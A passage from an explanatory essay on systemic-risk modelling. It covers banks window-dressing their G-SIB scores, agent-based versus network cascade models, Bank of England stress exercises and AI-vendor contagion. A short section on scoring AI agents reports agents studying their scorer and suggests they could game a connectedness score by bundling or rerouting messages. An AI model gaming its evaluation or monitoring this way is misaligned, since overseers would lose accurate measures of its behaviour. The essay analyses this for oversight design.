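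Other details support their explanation. Banks that expected to be just below a threshold made the largest cuts. Some banks also face a domestic surcharge, and only the larger of the two applies. Those with a higher domestic surcharge had less reason to lower their global score, and they cut derivatives less on average. Data for euro-area banks begin only in 2014, after regulators had introduced the scoring. Some banks may have started adjusting before then, which would make the estimate too low.

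The Financial Services Forum, which represents the US G-SIBs and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the evidence. Its paper *GSIB scores and window dressing* argues that US data from 2018 to 2023 show no clear case of systematic window-dressing, and that other economic forces may affect G-SIBs and other banks alike. The data begin after the surcharge took effect, so they can't show whether banks' behaviour changed at that point.

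A static cascade model that uses year-end data would therefore start from unusually low derivatives holdings. Because some banks cut more than others, it could also rank banks wrongly.

### Cosmetic cuts, lower risk and displaced risk

Window-dressing is cosmetic if the activity returns in January. Naylor and colleagues measured it as

[(Q3 − Q4) + (next Q1 − Q4)] / average of Q3 and next Q1.

On this measure, a bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100 registers 20%, twice the actual dip. A bank that stays at 90 registers about 11%, so the measure also picks up lasting cuts, though less strongly. The totals for euro-area and US banks fall and rebound sharply, which suggests much of the reduction was temporary.

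Even a lasting cut in the indicator can do little to reduce a bank's risk. Suppose a bank holds two swaps of €100 million each, with different partners, that exactly offset each other. Cancelling both removes €200 million from the indicator but leaves the bank's exposure to interest rates unchanged. It does end the bank's dealings with both partners, which removes the risk that either will default on it.

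The rule aims to make banks less risky, and it can do this even if a bank changes only its capital. In the A-B-C example, B failed only if A's outside assets fell by at least 55. A surcharge that added 10 to B's equity would raise that threshold to 65, but if B avoided the surcharge by window-dressing, the threshold would stay at 55.

We can't tell from a change in a bank's surcharge which response occurred. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that Japan's MUFG moved down a level in November 2026, which lowered its surcharge from 1.5% to 1%. A bank's score can fall because the bank shrank, because it looked smaller on one day, or because other banks grew. The Basel Committee, which designed the score, notes that one bank's window-dressing also raises the scores of banks that don't do it.

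Activity can also move to firms without a surcharge. If a G-SIB makes fewer loans, its customers may borrow from a smaller bank or an investment fund. The G-SIB's score would fall, but the loans would still be in the financial system, perhaps with less capital behind them. Derivatives probably can't move as far, because the 70 banks in the study by Naylor and colleagues hold 97% of the global total. But only 24 of those banks had ever been G-SIBs, so some contracts could have moved to the other 46.

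Regulators may soon find such moves harder to see. Banks with exposures above €200 billion take part in the scoring exercise. Raising the threshold to €350 billion could spare 24 banks from reporting, according to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026).

Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that large US banks urged the Federal Reserve to change its version of the scoring formula so that they would look smaller relative to the whole economy.

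### Averages and random dates

The usual reply is that better measurement can prevent much of this. In March 2024, the Basel Committee (2024) proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the reporting year. Three trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, opposed daily and monthly averages as too burdensome and pointed out that banks could already report at each quarter-end. On 16 October 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to address window-dressing and a new consultation on how it calculates the scores.

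How well averaging works depends on how many dates are included in the average. Suppose a bank normally holds 100 in derivatives and can cut this to 80 for four days at a time, in a year of 250 trading days.

| Data used | Reported value after one cut at year-end | Days of cuts needed to report 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end only | 80 | 4 |
| Average of quarter-ends | 95 | 16 |
| Average of month-ends | 98.3 | 48 |
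| Daily average | 99.7 | 250 |

With a daily average, the bank can report 80 only by holding 80 all year, which is a lasting cut. With quarter-end data, it could still report 80 by dipping to 80 four times a year. Banks already make similar temporary cuts for the leverage ratio, which compares their capital with their total exposures. Aldasoro and colleagues (2022), cited by Naylor and colleagues, compared EU banks, which could calculate the ratio from quarter-end positions, with banks elsewhere that had to average daily ones. The EU banks withdrew significantly more from repo markets at quarter-ends.

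Scoring banks on a single random date would also work on average, because a four-day cut would have only a 1.6% chance of including that date. But one day's data might be unusual by chance, which could give a bank near a threshold the wrong surcharge.

Supervisors' judgement may also help. Banks just above a threshold seemed to window-dress less than those just below it. Naylor and colleagues suggest that the banks above it may have expected supervisors to put them back in the higher category anyway.

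Neither averaging nor random dates would prevent a bank from permanently cancelling offsetting swaps or passing business to firms without a surcharge. Regulators need measures closer to the risk and data on more firms to detect those responses.

### Scores for AI agents

There seems to be no published study of AI agents scored for systemic importance, so the bank evidence can only suggest what might happen. A regulator could score a developer on how connected its agents are or on how many of them depend on the same model.

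The developer could improve either score without reducing the risk. If ten agents all exchange messages directly, each has nine links. Sending everything through one shared service would cut that to one link each, but a fault in the service could reach all ten. Similarly, replacing one model with four slightly modified copies would cut the largest model's share from 100% to 25%, but a flaw in the original would probably still affect every agent.

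A developer could also lower the risk, for example by removing unnecessary links or moving half the agents to a model with different weaknesses. It could instead hand tasks to another company's agents, which would improve its own score but might leave the whole population just as connected. Developers can probably make these changes faster than banks, since reconfiguring software doesn't require a trading partner's consent.

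Agents might also respond to being scored. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident studied their scorer to learn how they were judged, though it graded tasks rather than connections. An agent that wanted a lower connectedness score could combine several messages into one or send them through another agent.

Honest reactions can also cause trouble if many agents see the same score. Suppose 600 agents use provider A, 400 use provider B, and a public score rates A as too dominant. If 100 of A's agents switch to B, the split is even. If half of them switch, B has 700 agents, and 350 of those could move to A once B is rated too dominant. If this continues, the larger provider's share settles at about two thirds, but which provider is larger changes every round. Telling only some of the agents to switch would avoid this.

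Operators have some advantages over bank regulators. They can calculate a score continuously from message logs, so there is no reporting date to prepare for, but the logs miss messages that agents send by other routes. They can also use tests that are harder to fake, such as giving every agent the same new, randomly chosen problems and counting how many make the same mistake. Renaming a model wouldn't change that count. Hiding the score from the agents would make it harder for them to react, but the developer would still have a reason to improve the score.

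## Simulation: agent-based models compared with network models

Before introducing a score, an operator could test it by simulating how agents would respond. An agent-based model does this by giving each participant its own decision rule and computing the aggregate outcome. Network models of default also represent participants individually, but those participants make far fewer decisions.

### When a large lender fails

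Suppose a lender has lent 100 to each of five funds and then fails because of losses elsewhere. Each fund holds 10 in cash and 140 in the same bonds, so its equity is 50. In the clearing model, the funds still owe the money and can all pay it, so they lose nothing when the lender's creditors do.

In an agent-based model, the modeller must also decide what the funds do when their loans fall due. If three find a new lender and two don't, those two sell enough bonds to raise 90 each, which lowers the price by 10%. Each of the other three then loses 14 of its 50 in equity, even though it replaced its own loan.

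| | Network model of default | Agent-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Debts, assets and a payment rule | Balance sheets, a decision rule for each institution and a rule for how prices respond |
| Output | Final payments and defaults | Each institution's actions, and prices, step by step |
| What a user can learn afterwards | Which unpaid debts caused each default | Which decisions led to a default, and whether another rule would have prevented it |

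The two kinds of model overlap, because a network model is an agent-based model with very simple agents. *Models of Financial Stability and Their Application in Stress Tests* (Aymanns, Farmer and colleagues, 2018) says that anyone who builds an agent-based model of finance must decide what is on each institution's balance sheet, what determines its actions and how markets respond. The clearing model specifies all three. Institutions have debts and outside assets, they pay as much as they can, and prices never change.

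Many agent-based models also contain a network. *An Agent-based Model of Contagion in Financial Networks*, a 2017 simulation of the repo market, began with 100 solvent banks. A shock made seven fail immediately, and 43 had failed by the time the system settled. Meanwhile, the discount that lenders applied to collateral rose to as much as 100%, at which point the collateral supports no loan. Running the model again with the discount held fixed would show how many of the 36 later failures depended on its rise.

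### A bank that borrows more in calm markets

Aymanns and colleagues argue that simulation allows for more participants, more realistic institutional limits and several channels of contagion at once. Models that solve for an equilibrium usually have to simplify all of these. Researchers can also observe behavioural rules directly, but not the utility that equilibrium models assume people maximize.

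Caccioli describes an example by Aymanns and Farmer, apparently the one in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (2014), where banks use past volatility to decide how much to borrow. An extended version has one such bank and one investor who never borrows. Each period of a simplified version, with made-up numbers, could run as follows:

1. The bank updates its estimate of how much prices vary: new variance = 0.9 × old variance + 0.1 × (latest price change)².
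2. It takes the square root to get volatility, and sets its target leverage at 20 divided by the volatility in per cent.
3. It buys or sells assets to reach the target.
4. The other investor buys when the price is below its own estimate of fair value and sells when it is above. The price settles where their trades match.

Suppose the bank's estimate of volatility starts at 2% a week, but the price then moves by only 1% a week. The last column shows what happens if the price suddenly falls by 3%.

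| Quiet weeks so far | Estimated volatility | Target leverage | Share of assets the bank must sell after a 3% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 10 | 32% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 14 | 48% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 19 | 66% |

After 30 quiet weeks, the same fall in price forces the bank to sell twice as much. This counts only the first sales, before they lower the price further and force more. In the full model, leverage and prices rise gradually and then crash.

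Aymanns and colleagues suggest, as an alternative hypothesis, that risk management of this kind may have been a bigger cause of the 2008 crisis than the housing bubble, which may only have triggered it. A simulation that produces a similar crash makes the hypothesis more plausible, but other mechanisms could produce one too.

### A forecasting test

Researchers can also use agent-based models to make testable forecasts. *Developing a Unified Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* quotes Farmer and Foley (2009), who thought a useful forecasting model of the real economy might be possible but would be a huge undertaking, like climate modelling.

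Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, built one for Austria, with an agent for every person and every business. They started it from 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and compared the average forecast with those of four standard models:

- An AR(1) model forecasts a variable using only that variable's previous value.
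- A VAR does the same for several variables together.
- A VECM also uses long-run relationships between the variables.
- A DSGE model, the kind many central banks use, derives its forecasts from households and firms that plan ahead.

The table shows the typical error in GDP forecasts, in per cent. Some values are calculated from the percentage improvements that Poledna and colleagues report.

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 12 quarters ahead |
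|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| AR(1) | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |

At a horizon of 12 quarters, the agent-based model's error was about half the VAR's, but the AR(1) model's error was slightly smaller, and the VECM had the smallest error at every horizon. The agent-based model may have performed similarly to the AR(1) model because its simulated firms use an AR(1) rule to predict growth and then plan their production accordingly.

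Poledna and colleagues claim only that their model can compete with standard ones, and the results support this. Its GDP forecasts were not significantly better or worse than those of the VAR or the AR(1) model at any horizon. The test could not easily have detected a difference at 12 quarters, since the data cover only about three separate three-year periods. The model also provides detail that an AR(1) model of GDP can't, such as forecasts for individual industries. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends the model with features such as housing markets.

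However, the test provides little evidence about cascades, because the forecast period began after the 2008 crisis and ended before the pandemic. A model could do well without predicting how people behave in a collapse. Poledna and colleagues also used revised data that forecasters would not have had at the time.

### Too many rules that fit

Critics say that agent-based models have so many adjustable parameters that they can match any pattern in the data. Even a simple rule can be hard to identify. Suppose the records show that funds sold 4% of their assets each time prices fell by 2%. The funds may sell twice the percentage fall, or 4% after any fall. Both rules fit the records perfectly, but after a 10% fall the first predicts sales of 20% and the second predicts 4%.

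Poledna and colleagues reply to this criticism by taking most parameters from official statistics or accounting identities instead of adjusting them until the forecasts fit. This greatly reduces their freedom to tune the model. But tax rates and the number of firms in each industry don't show how firms would react to a run on their bank. Some values are also still assumptions, such as the 5% of its debt that every firm repays each quarter.

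Another reply is sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller changes the parameters to see whether the conclusion still holds. This becomes difficult in large models. Testing every combination of three values for each of 20 parameters would take about 3.5 billion runs. Changing one parameter at a time takes only 41 runs, but misses cases where two changes matter only together. Aymanns and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity is harder to understand in simulations than in models that researchers can solve on paper.

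The causes of a result can also be hard to trace. In the A-B-C example, anyone can follow the missing 40 from A to B. In a simulation with millions of agents, a bankruptcy may result from thousands of small decisions and some random draws. Published code lets others repeat the result, but they still have to work out its cause, for instance by switching off one rule at a time.

Comparing agent-based models with simple benchmarks helps with all these problems. If the AR(1) model forecasts GDP just as well, including the extra agents needs another justification, such as showing what a policy would do. But that use is open to the Lucas critique, and Aymanns and colleagues concede that models with fixed behavioural rules typically fail it.

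### Asking the firms

A modeller who doesn't know how firms would react can ask them. The Bank of England did this with about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, funds and clearing houses in its *System-wide exploratory scenario* (2024). The scenario covered ten business days in which UK government bonds (gilts) and corporate bonds fell sharply in value and a hedge fund defaulted. The exercise had two main rounds, the first of which began in November 2023.

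1. In the first round, the firms estimated their losses and said what they would do and why. The Bank added up their answers, scaled them to the whole market and looked for plans that were incompatible.
2. In the second round, the Bank told firms about these mismatches and made the scenario worse to reflect what they had collectively done. Corporate bonds fell further and loans became harder to get. The firms then revised their plans.

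The clearest mismatch was in repo loans. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo borrowing as an option for raising cash urgently. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund that every participating bank would have refused. The banks had enough money and capital to lend more, and nearly always agreed to renew existing loans. But they worried about borrowers defaulting and would have increased lending to fewer than a fifth of the clients in the exercise. A model in which banks lend whenever they have enough money and capital would not have predicted these refusals.

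Some insurers also sold assets as a precaution while still far from their risk limits. A rule that makes firms sell only when they reach a limit would leave out those sales.

In the corporate bond market, banks were willing to buy about £4 billion of bonds from clients, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. Other firms wanted to sell much more, which left about £3 billion without a buyer in the first round. Lower prices in the second round attracted some buyers, but about £2 billion remained unsold. Many potential buyers said they would need weeks or months to enter the market. A simulation in which investors buy as soon as the price looks low would have overstated the market's stability.

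A fixed rule could also have overstated the danger. In the 2022 gilt crisis, falling prices created a large new need for cash, which set off a spiral of further sales. The Bank of England found no sign that falling corporate bond prices would do the same. A model that applied the 2022 reaction to corporate bonds would have predicted a spiral that firms did not expect.

Firms were describing what they would do, and the Bank notes that decision-makers might be more cautious in a real crisis. The corporate bond market had not settled after two rounds, so the exercise doesn't show how far prices would have fallen. The results also depended on the date of the shock. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market in October 2023, but a year later they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimates that if the shock had hit then and banks had cut their repo lending to hedge funds by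 10%, gilt sales could have more than doubled.

A simulation could use the firms' answers as decision rules and test them against many more shocks. *Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions* (Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, 2020) provides a framework for this kind of model, with different types of institution and several interacting channels of contagion. Farmer and colleagues argue that regulators should make more use of system-wide tests, alongside tests of individual institutions, when setting capital buffers.

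### Language models in place of people

Researchers also use language models as simulated people so that they don't have to write decision rules by hand. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared language models with people who had played a cooperation game on networks of about 600 players. The researchers tried nine models, chose the one whose overall level of cooperation was closest to the people's, and gave it the same networks and payoffs.

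Cooperation among the simulated players, as among people, fell early and then levelled off, and it was similar on both networks. But the simulated players differed less from one another than people did. On the regular network, where everyone had four neighbours, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among the simulated players.

Their decision rules differed too. On the regular network, the simulated players' chance of cooperating again after they had cooperated typically differed from that of people by about 40 percentage points. After defecting, people were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had cooperated, while simulated players were less likely to. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with ones that chose at random reduced but did not remove these errors.

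The researchers also compared fixed partners with partners reshuffled every round. The table shows average cooperation.

| Network | People, fixed | People, reshuffled | Language model, fixed | Language model, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 37% | 29% | 29% | 24% |
| Uneven | 41% | 32% | 31% | 36% |

Reshuffling was associated with less cooperation among people on both networks, but with more among simulated players on the uneven network. This difference may be partly due to chance, because the main results seem to come from single runs. Still, someone relying on this simulation could have concluded that reshuffling would help people cooperate on the uneven network. A model that matches the total under one set of conditions can still be wrong when the conditions change, because its agents may reach that total for different reasons than people do.

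This gap between people and language models matters less when the agents under study are language models. A simulation of AI trading agents doesn't need to reproduce human decisions, and the operator can run the actual agents in it instead of guessing their rules or inferring them from a measured response function.

The simulated agents then have to match the deployed ones, including their prompts, tools, memory and incentives. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found very different levels of cooperation among their nine models, and even between versions of the same model with different safety training, so a test might stop being valid after a model update. Human behaviour still matters wherever people can overrule the agents or withdraw their money. For example, a simulation of a bank run in which AI agents withdraw deposits would need realistic customers if those customers could tell their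 agents to stop.

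## From models to decisions: how far the estimates can be trusted

The four kinds of result that might carry over from a static model are also the kinds a decision-maker might want from any cascade model. They require different data and have different track records.

| What the decision-maker wants | Data required | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism to watch for | One well-documented case or experiment | Good. Bank runs, forced sales and the spread of errors between AI agents have all occurred |
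| A ranking of nodes or networks | A rough map, and how nodes respond to one another | Mixed. Hubs were the most dangerous positions on fixed networks, but the safest network varied with the message |
| The distance from a threshold | Rates of spread and recovery, numbers of contacts, and how links change | Good in one experiment with measured agents on fixed networks, untested where agents choose partners |
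| The probability or size of a loss | All of the above, plus how often shocks occur | Poor for financial crises, with almost no data for AI agents |

Probabilities are especially hard to estimate because serious cascades are rare. Ten years without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual probability as high as 26%. An operator can plant a fault in a sandbox a thousand times and learn how often it spreads, but not how often such a fault will arise in use.

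### What supervisors can reconstruct

Central banks use contagion models in some stress tests. They first estimate what a recession or a market fall would cost each bank, then add the losses that banks would pass on to one another. Austria's central bank built a clearing model into its Systemic Risk Monitor for this purpose. The second step requires knowing how much each bank has lent to each of the others, but supervisors often know only each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks.

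Suppose banks A and B have each lent 100, and banks C and D have each borrowed 100. A and B may each have lent 50 to both borrowers, or A may have lent only to C and B only to D. Both networks match the totals. If C defaults and pays nothing, how the loss is split between A and B depends on which network is real.

| Equity of each lender | Loans spread evenly | One borrower each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Neither lender fails | A fails |
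| 40 | Both lenders fail | A fails |

The totals show that C's default costs its lenders 100, but not which lenders fail. No single kind of network is always the cautious assumption, because lending spread evenly is safer than uneven lending when equity is 60 and more dangerous when it is 40.

In *The missing links*, Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues (2018) tested reconstruction methods on real networks from 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions. The best method depended on whether they compared the links or the amounts. A supervisor may therefore need one method to estimate which banks deal with each other and another to estimate how much they owe.

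An operator with complete message logs doesn't need to reconstruct the links between its own agents, but links to other companies' agents are harder to see. A model provider's bills, for example, show how much each customer used the model but not which agents depended on the answers.

### An error of 10%

Even with a good map, a small error in the transmission rate can matter a great deal. The table shows what happens if the true rate is 10% below or above the estimate. It applies the branching model from the discussion of blackouts to a very large population with random contacts.

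| Estimated new failures per failure | If the true rate is 10% lower | If the true rate is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Average cascade of 1.8 failures | Average cascade of 2.2 failures |
| 0.9 | Average cascade of 5 failures | Average cascade of 100 failures |
| 1.0 | Average cascade of 10 failures | 18% chance of reaching 18% of the population |
| 2.0 | 73% chance of reaching 73% of the population | 84% chance of reaching 84% of the population |

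The error matters most close to the threshold, where it can change the estimate from a minor incident to a very large one. It hardly matters well below the threshold, and above it the estimate is alarming with or without the error.

Reducing the error takes a lot of data. Suppose each failed agent exposes 20 others, and each of them fails with probability 4.5%, so each failure causes 0.9 new failures on average. Estimating that probability to within 10% takes about 8,200 independent exposures, and estimating it to within 1% takes about 815,000. An operator could collect these in a sandbox, but might have to collect them again after a model update. For banks, nobody can observe thousands of comparable failures.

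Staying far from the threshold may be easier than measuring the distance to it precisely. If the estimate is 0.5, the true rate could be nearly twice as high before small faults began to cause very large cascades. This margin doesn't protect against a failure that is already widespread, because rewiring can let a large contagion survive below the invasion threshold.

### A compromised AI vendor

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) models an attack on a company that supplies AI services to many banks. The attack spreads between vendors that share a customer and disrupts the banks that use them. Losses then pass between banks through loans. When the attack starts at one of the most critical vendors, it impairs an average of 128 of the 220 banks at its peak. About eight banks default, and the loss averages $1.6 trillion.

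All the data are synthetic. Leytes generated the vendors, banks, loans and past incidents from probability distributions meant to resemble published patterns, and warns against treating any of the results as a forecast for a real institution.

Leytes also trained an early-warning model to identify the vendors whose compromise would cause a cascade. It achieved an AUROC of 0.82, meaning it ranked a dangerous vendor above a harmless one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the same simulator produced both the shocks and the correct answers, which Leytes acknowledges biases the result upward. In the synthetic incident records, a formula makes a cascade more likely when the incident is severe and the vendor is critical or slow to fix faults. The early-warning model receives information on all three, so it may largely have learned the assumptions built into that formula.

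Simpler methods did almost as well. Random forest, a standard machine-learning method, scored 0.805, and ranking vendors only by how much they supplied to the largest banks scored 0.744. If the test included each of the 60 vendors once and 20 of them were dangerous, the margin of error would be about 0.12, ten times the 0.012 lead over random forest. Testing both methods on the same vendors would make the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to establish so small a lead.

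Even a perfect AUROC would say nothing about the $1.6 trillion, because it measures only whether the vendors are in the right order. The loss depends on assumed rates. Leytes gives the reproduction number among vendors as

R₀ = αk/γ = 0.10 × 41 / 0.18 = 22.8.

Here α is the chance per time step that a compromised vendor infects another vendor with which it shares a customer, k is the average number of vendors that share a customer with a given vendor, and γ is the chance per step that a compromised vendor recovers. Leytes recommends faster patching, which reduced losses in the simulations. But by this formula R₀ would still be 4.1 even if every vendor recovered after one step, so patching alone could not stop the spread.

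If α were 0.004 instead of 0.10, R₀ would be 0.9 and the attack would die out among vendors. Leytes acknowledges that real attacks move through shared code and identity systems, not just shared customers, so the lower value may be at least as realistic. The banks in the model also keep using a compromised vendor until it recovers, so the model can't show whether switching vendors would limit the damage or overload the vendors that still work.

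### A threshold for AI-generated errors

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, studied errors that pass from AI systems to people and then back into AI training data. If e is the average error in people's beliefs and q is the error in AI output, their simplified model is

new e = (1 − δ)[α(1 − μ)e + μ(1 − κ)q]

new q = γq + (1 − γ)e.

People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Errors grow by a factor α as people repeat them, and people correct or forget a share δ of them. A regulator filters out a share κ of AI errors before they reach anyone. Older data make up a share γ of AI training data.

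At the threshold, errors neither grow nor shrink, so the second equation gives q = e. Substituting this into the first shows that errors die out if

(1 − δ)[α(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] < 1.

Suppose α is 1.2, μ is 30% and δ, the share of errors that people correct, is 10%. The regulator must then filter out about 10% of AI errors. If people correct 8% of errors instead, the requirement rises to 18%, and if they correct 12%, it falls to 1%. A regulator would need to know the correction rate very accurately to set the filter by this formula.

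Even the direction of the policy advice is doubtful. Bos and Bosi conclude that if errors would die out without AI, the regulator must filter more as AI's share of information grows. But by their own condition, such a society needs no filtering. Errors die out without AI when α(1 − δ) is below 1, and the left-hand side of the condition is then below 1 for any μ and κ.

Where the model requires filtering, the amount required falls as AI's share grows. With α at 1.2 and δ at 10%, it is 24% when AI supplies a fifth of people's information and 2% when AI supplies two fifths. This happens because people amplify one another's errors, while errors from AI enter without that amplification. Bos and Bosi's conclusion could hold if platforms amplified AI content more than other content. The feedback through training data is a plausible mechanism, but a regulator can't yet use the model to determine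 whether more AI calls for more filtering.

Some of their other results depend less on exact values. Strong divisions between communities leave the threshold unchanged but let errors persist for longer. For a given filtering budget, concentrating on the most influential sources works better than filtering everyone equally. However, the model's attention network is fixed, so people in it never stop listening to a source that misleads them.

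### Conclusions that don't need exact numbers

Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative parameters that they have not calibrated to data from deployed agents or markets. They still firmly conclude that monitoring and later detection can't remove the risk of a shared fault, and that dependence on any single foundation model must therefore be limited beforehand.

For irreversible harm, this conclusion holds only if review can't intercept the harmful action. That assumption is reasonable for an AI agent whose payments become final at once. If each payment were held for an hour, a reviewer could cancel it, and detection would be useful. An operator can check the assumption for a particular system without estimating any probabilities, so the argument can be useful even though its numbers are made up.

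### Prediction, description and preparation

Some researchers expect to do better than this by measuring agents directly. Baumann and Starnini's predictions for fixed networks are the best evidence for this approach, but the approach still has to be shown to work for agents that remember past events, use tools and choose their partners.

Other researchers describe what could go wrong without estimating how likely it is. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) develops scenarios about an electricity grid and social welfare. In the grid scenario, trading agents might all react alike or keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In the welfare scenario, interacting agents might end up scoring people's social behaviour although no one designed them to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) groups failures into miscoordination,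 conflict and collusion.

Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour that cannot be deduced from a system's individual components. Baumann and Starnini's success is compatible with this definition because they measured how an agent responds to others, not how it behaves alone. They also knew in advance which behaviour to measure. A response function for sharing posts would not have revealed that agents might build their own message board. Descriptive work can suggest such possibilities for researchers to test, but an operator with a limited budget can't use it to decide whether collusion or herding deserves more attention.

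Financial authorities have started to prepare without waiting for reliable forecasts. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed 12 practices for financial institutions in a June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They include adding AI-related scenarios to cyber exercises and planning for the failure of an outside supplier. The practices are not binding, and firms can choose among them and follow them without estimating how far a failure would spread. But sensible plans at individual firms can conflict, for instance if ten banks name the same backup supplier.

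In a letter published in April 2026, the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank said it was using scenario analysis and simulations, with tests focused on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

In June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability described some of this work in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). The Bank was running experiments with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub to find out which features of an agent's design could cause herding. Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

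Breeden also suggested exploring safeguards, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She asked whether important firms should have completely separate fallback systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from scratch. Another option is for one bank to provide another's basic services during a disruption, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme allows. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 had suggested that, because of AI-driven trading, authorities consider new circuit breakers and review margin requirements, the collateral that traders must post.

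The Bank of England's November *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warns that recent incidents show how hard it is to control agents, whether individually or in groups. It also cites outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as evidence that trouble at one provider can affect many firms. The committee wants firms to be able to recover quickly and supports continued work on the UK's rules for critical outside suppliers.

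At the same meeting, the committee kept a capital buffer for UK banks at 2% and confirmed a benchmark of around 13% for the system's total capital requirements. It drew on past stress tests to set the buffer. Its headline judgements on AI agents contain no comparable figure. Without one, it can still justify asking firms to prepare for agent failures, but it would need a loss estimate to decide how much extra capital they should hold.

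Authorities that act without a forecast still make assumptions. When they halt trading across a market, for example, they assume that a pause will let people or software correct the problem. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. Without an estimate of how often halts would help or harm, authorities can't easily decide how large a price fall should trigger one.

### Measures that don't need an accurate map

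Several protections work even if the estimated network is wrong, though each can fail for other reasons.

| Measure | Why it can work without an accurate map | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap what each agent can spend without approval | Total spending can't exceed the sum of the caps | Agents bypass the cap or cause harm that doesn't involve spending |
| Keep spare capital and cash | They absorb losses from any source | The loss is larger than the reserve |
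| Halt activity automatically | The trigger is a falling price or a rising error rate, not a particular link | The fault is hidden, or agents rush to act before the halt |
| Maintain clean backups and separate fallback systems | They restore service however the fault spread | The backup has the same fault |
| Reduce dependence on one model or supplier | It limits common failures even if agents never communicate | Different models make the same mistake |

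For example, if a company runs 1,000 agents and each can spend at most €500 a day without approval, they can't spend more than €500,000 a day between them, however they are connected. The company must enforce the cap outside the agents' control, and some legitimate purchases would have to wait for approval.

Other measures depend heavily on the map. These include shutting down a supposed hub, cutting selected links, and requiring more capital from the banks that appear most exposed in a model. Before relying on one of these, a decision-maker can repeat the calculation on several networks that fit the data. In the four-bank example, a limit on C's total borrowing reduces the loss from C's default in both possible networks. Extra capital for A is harder to justify because A, with equity of 60, needs it to survive C's default only if all of A's lending went to C.
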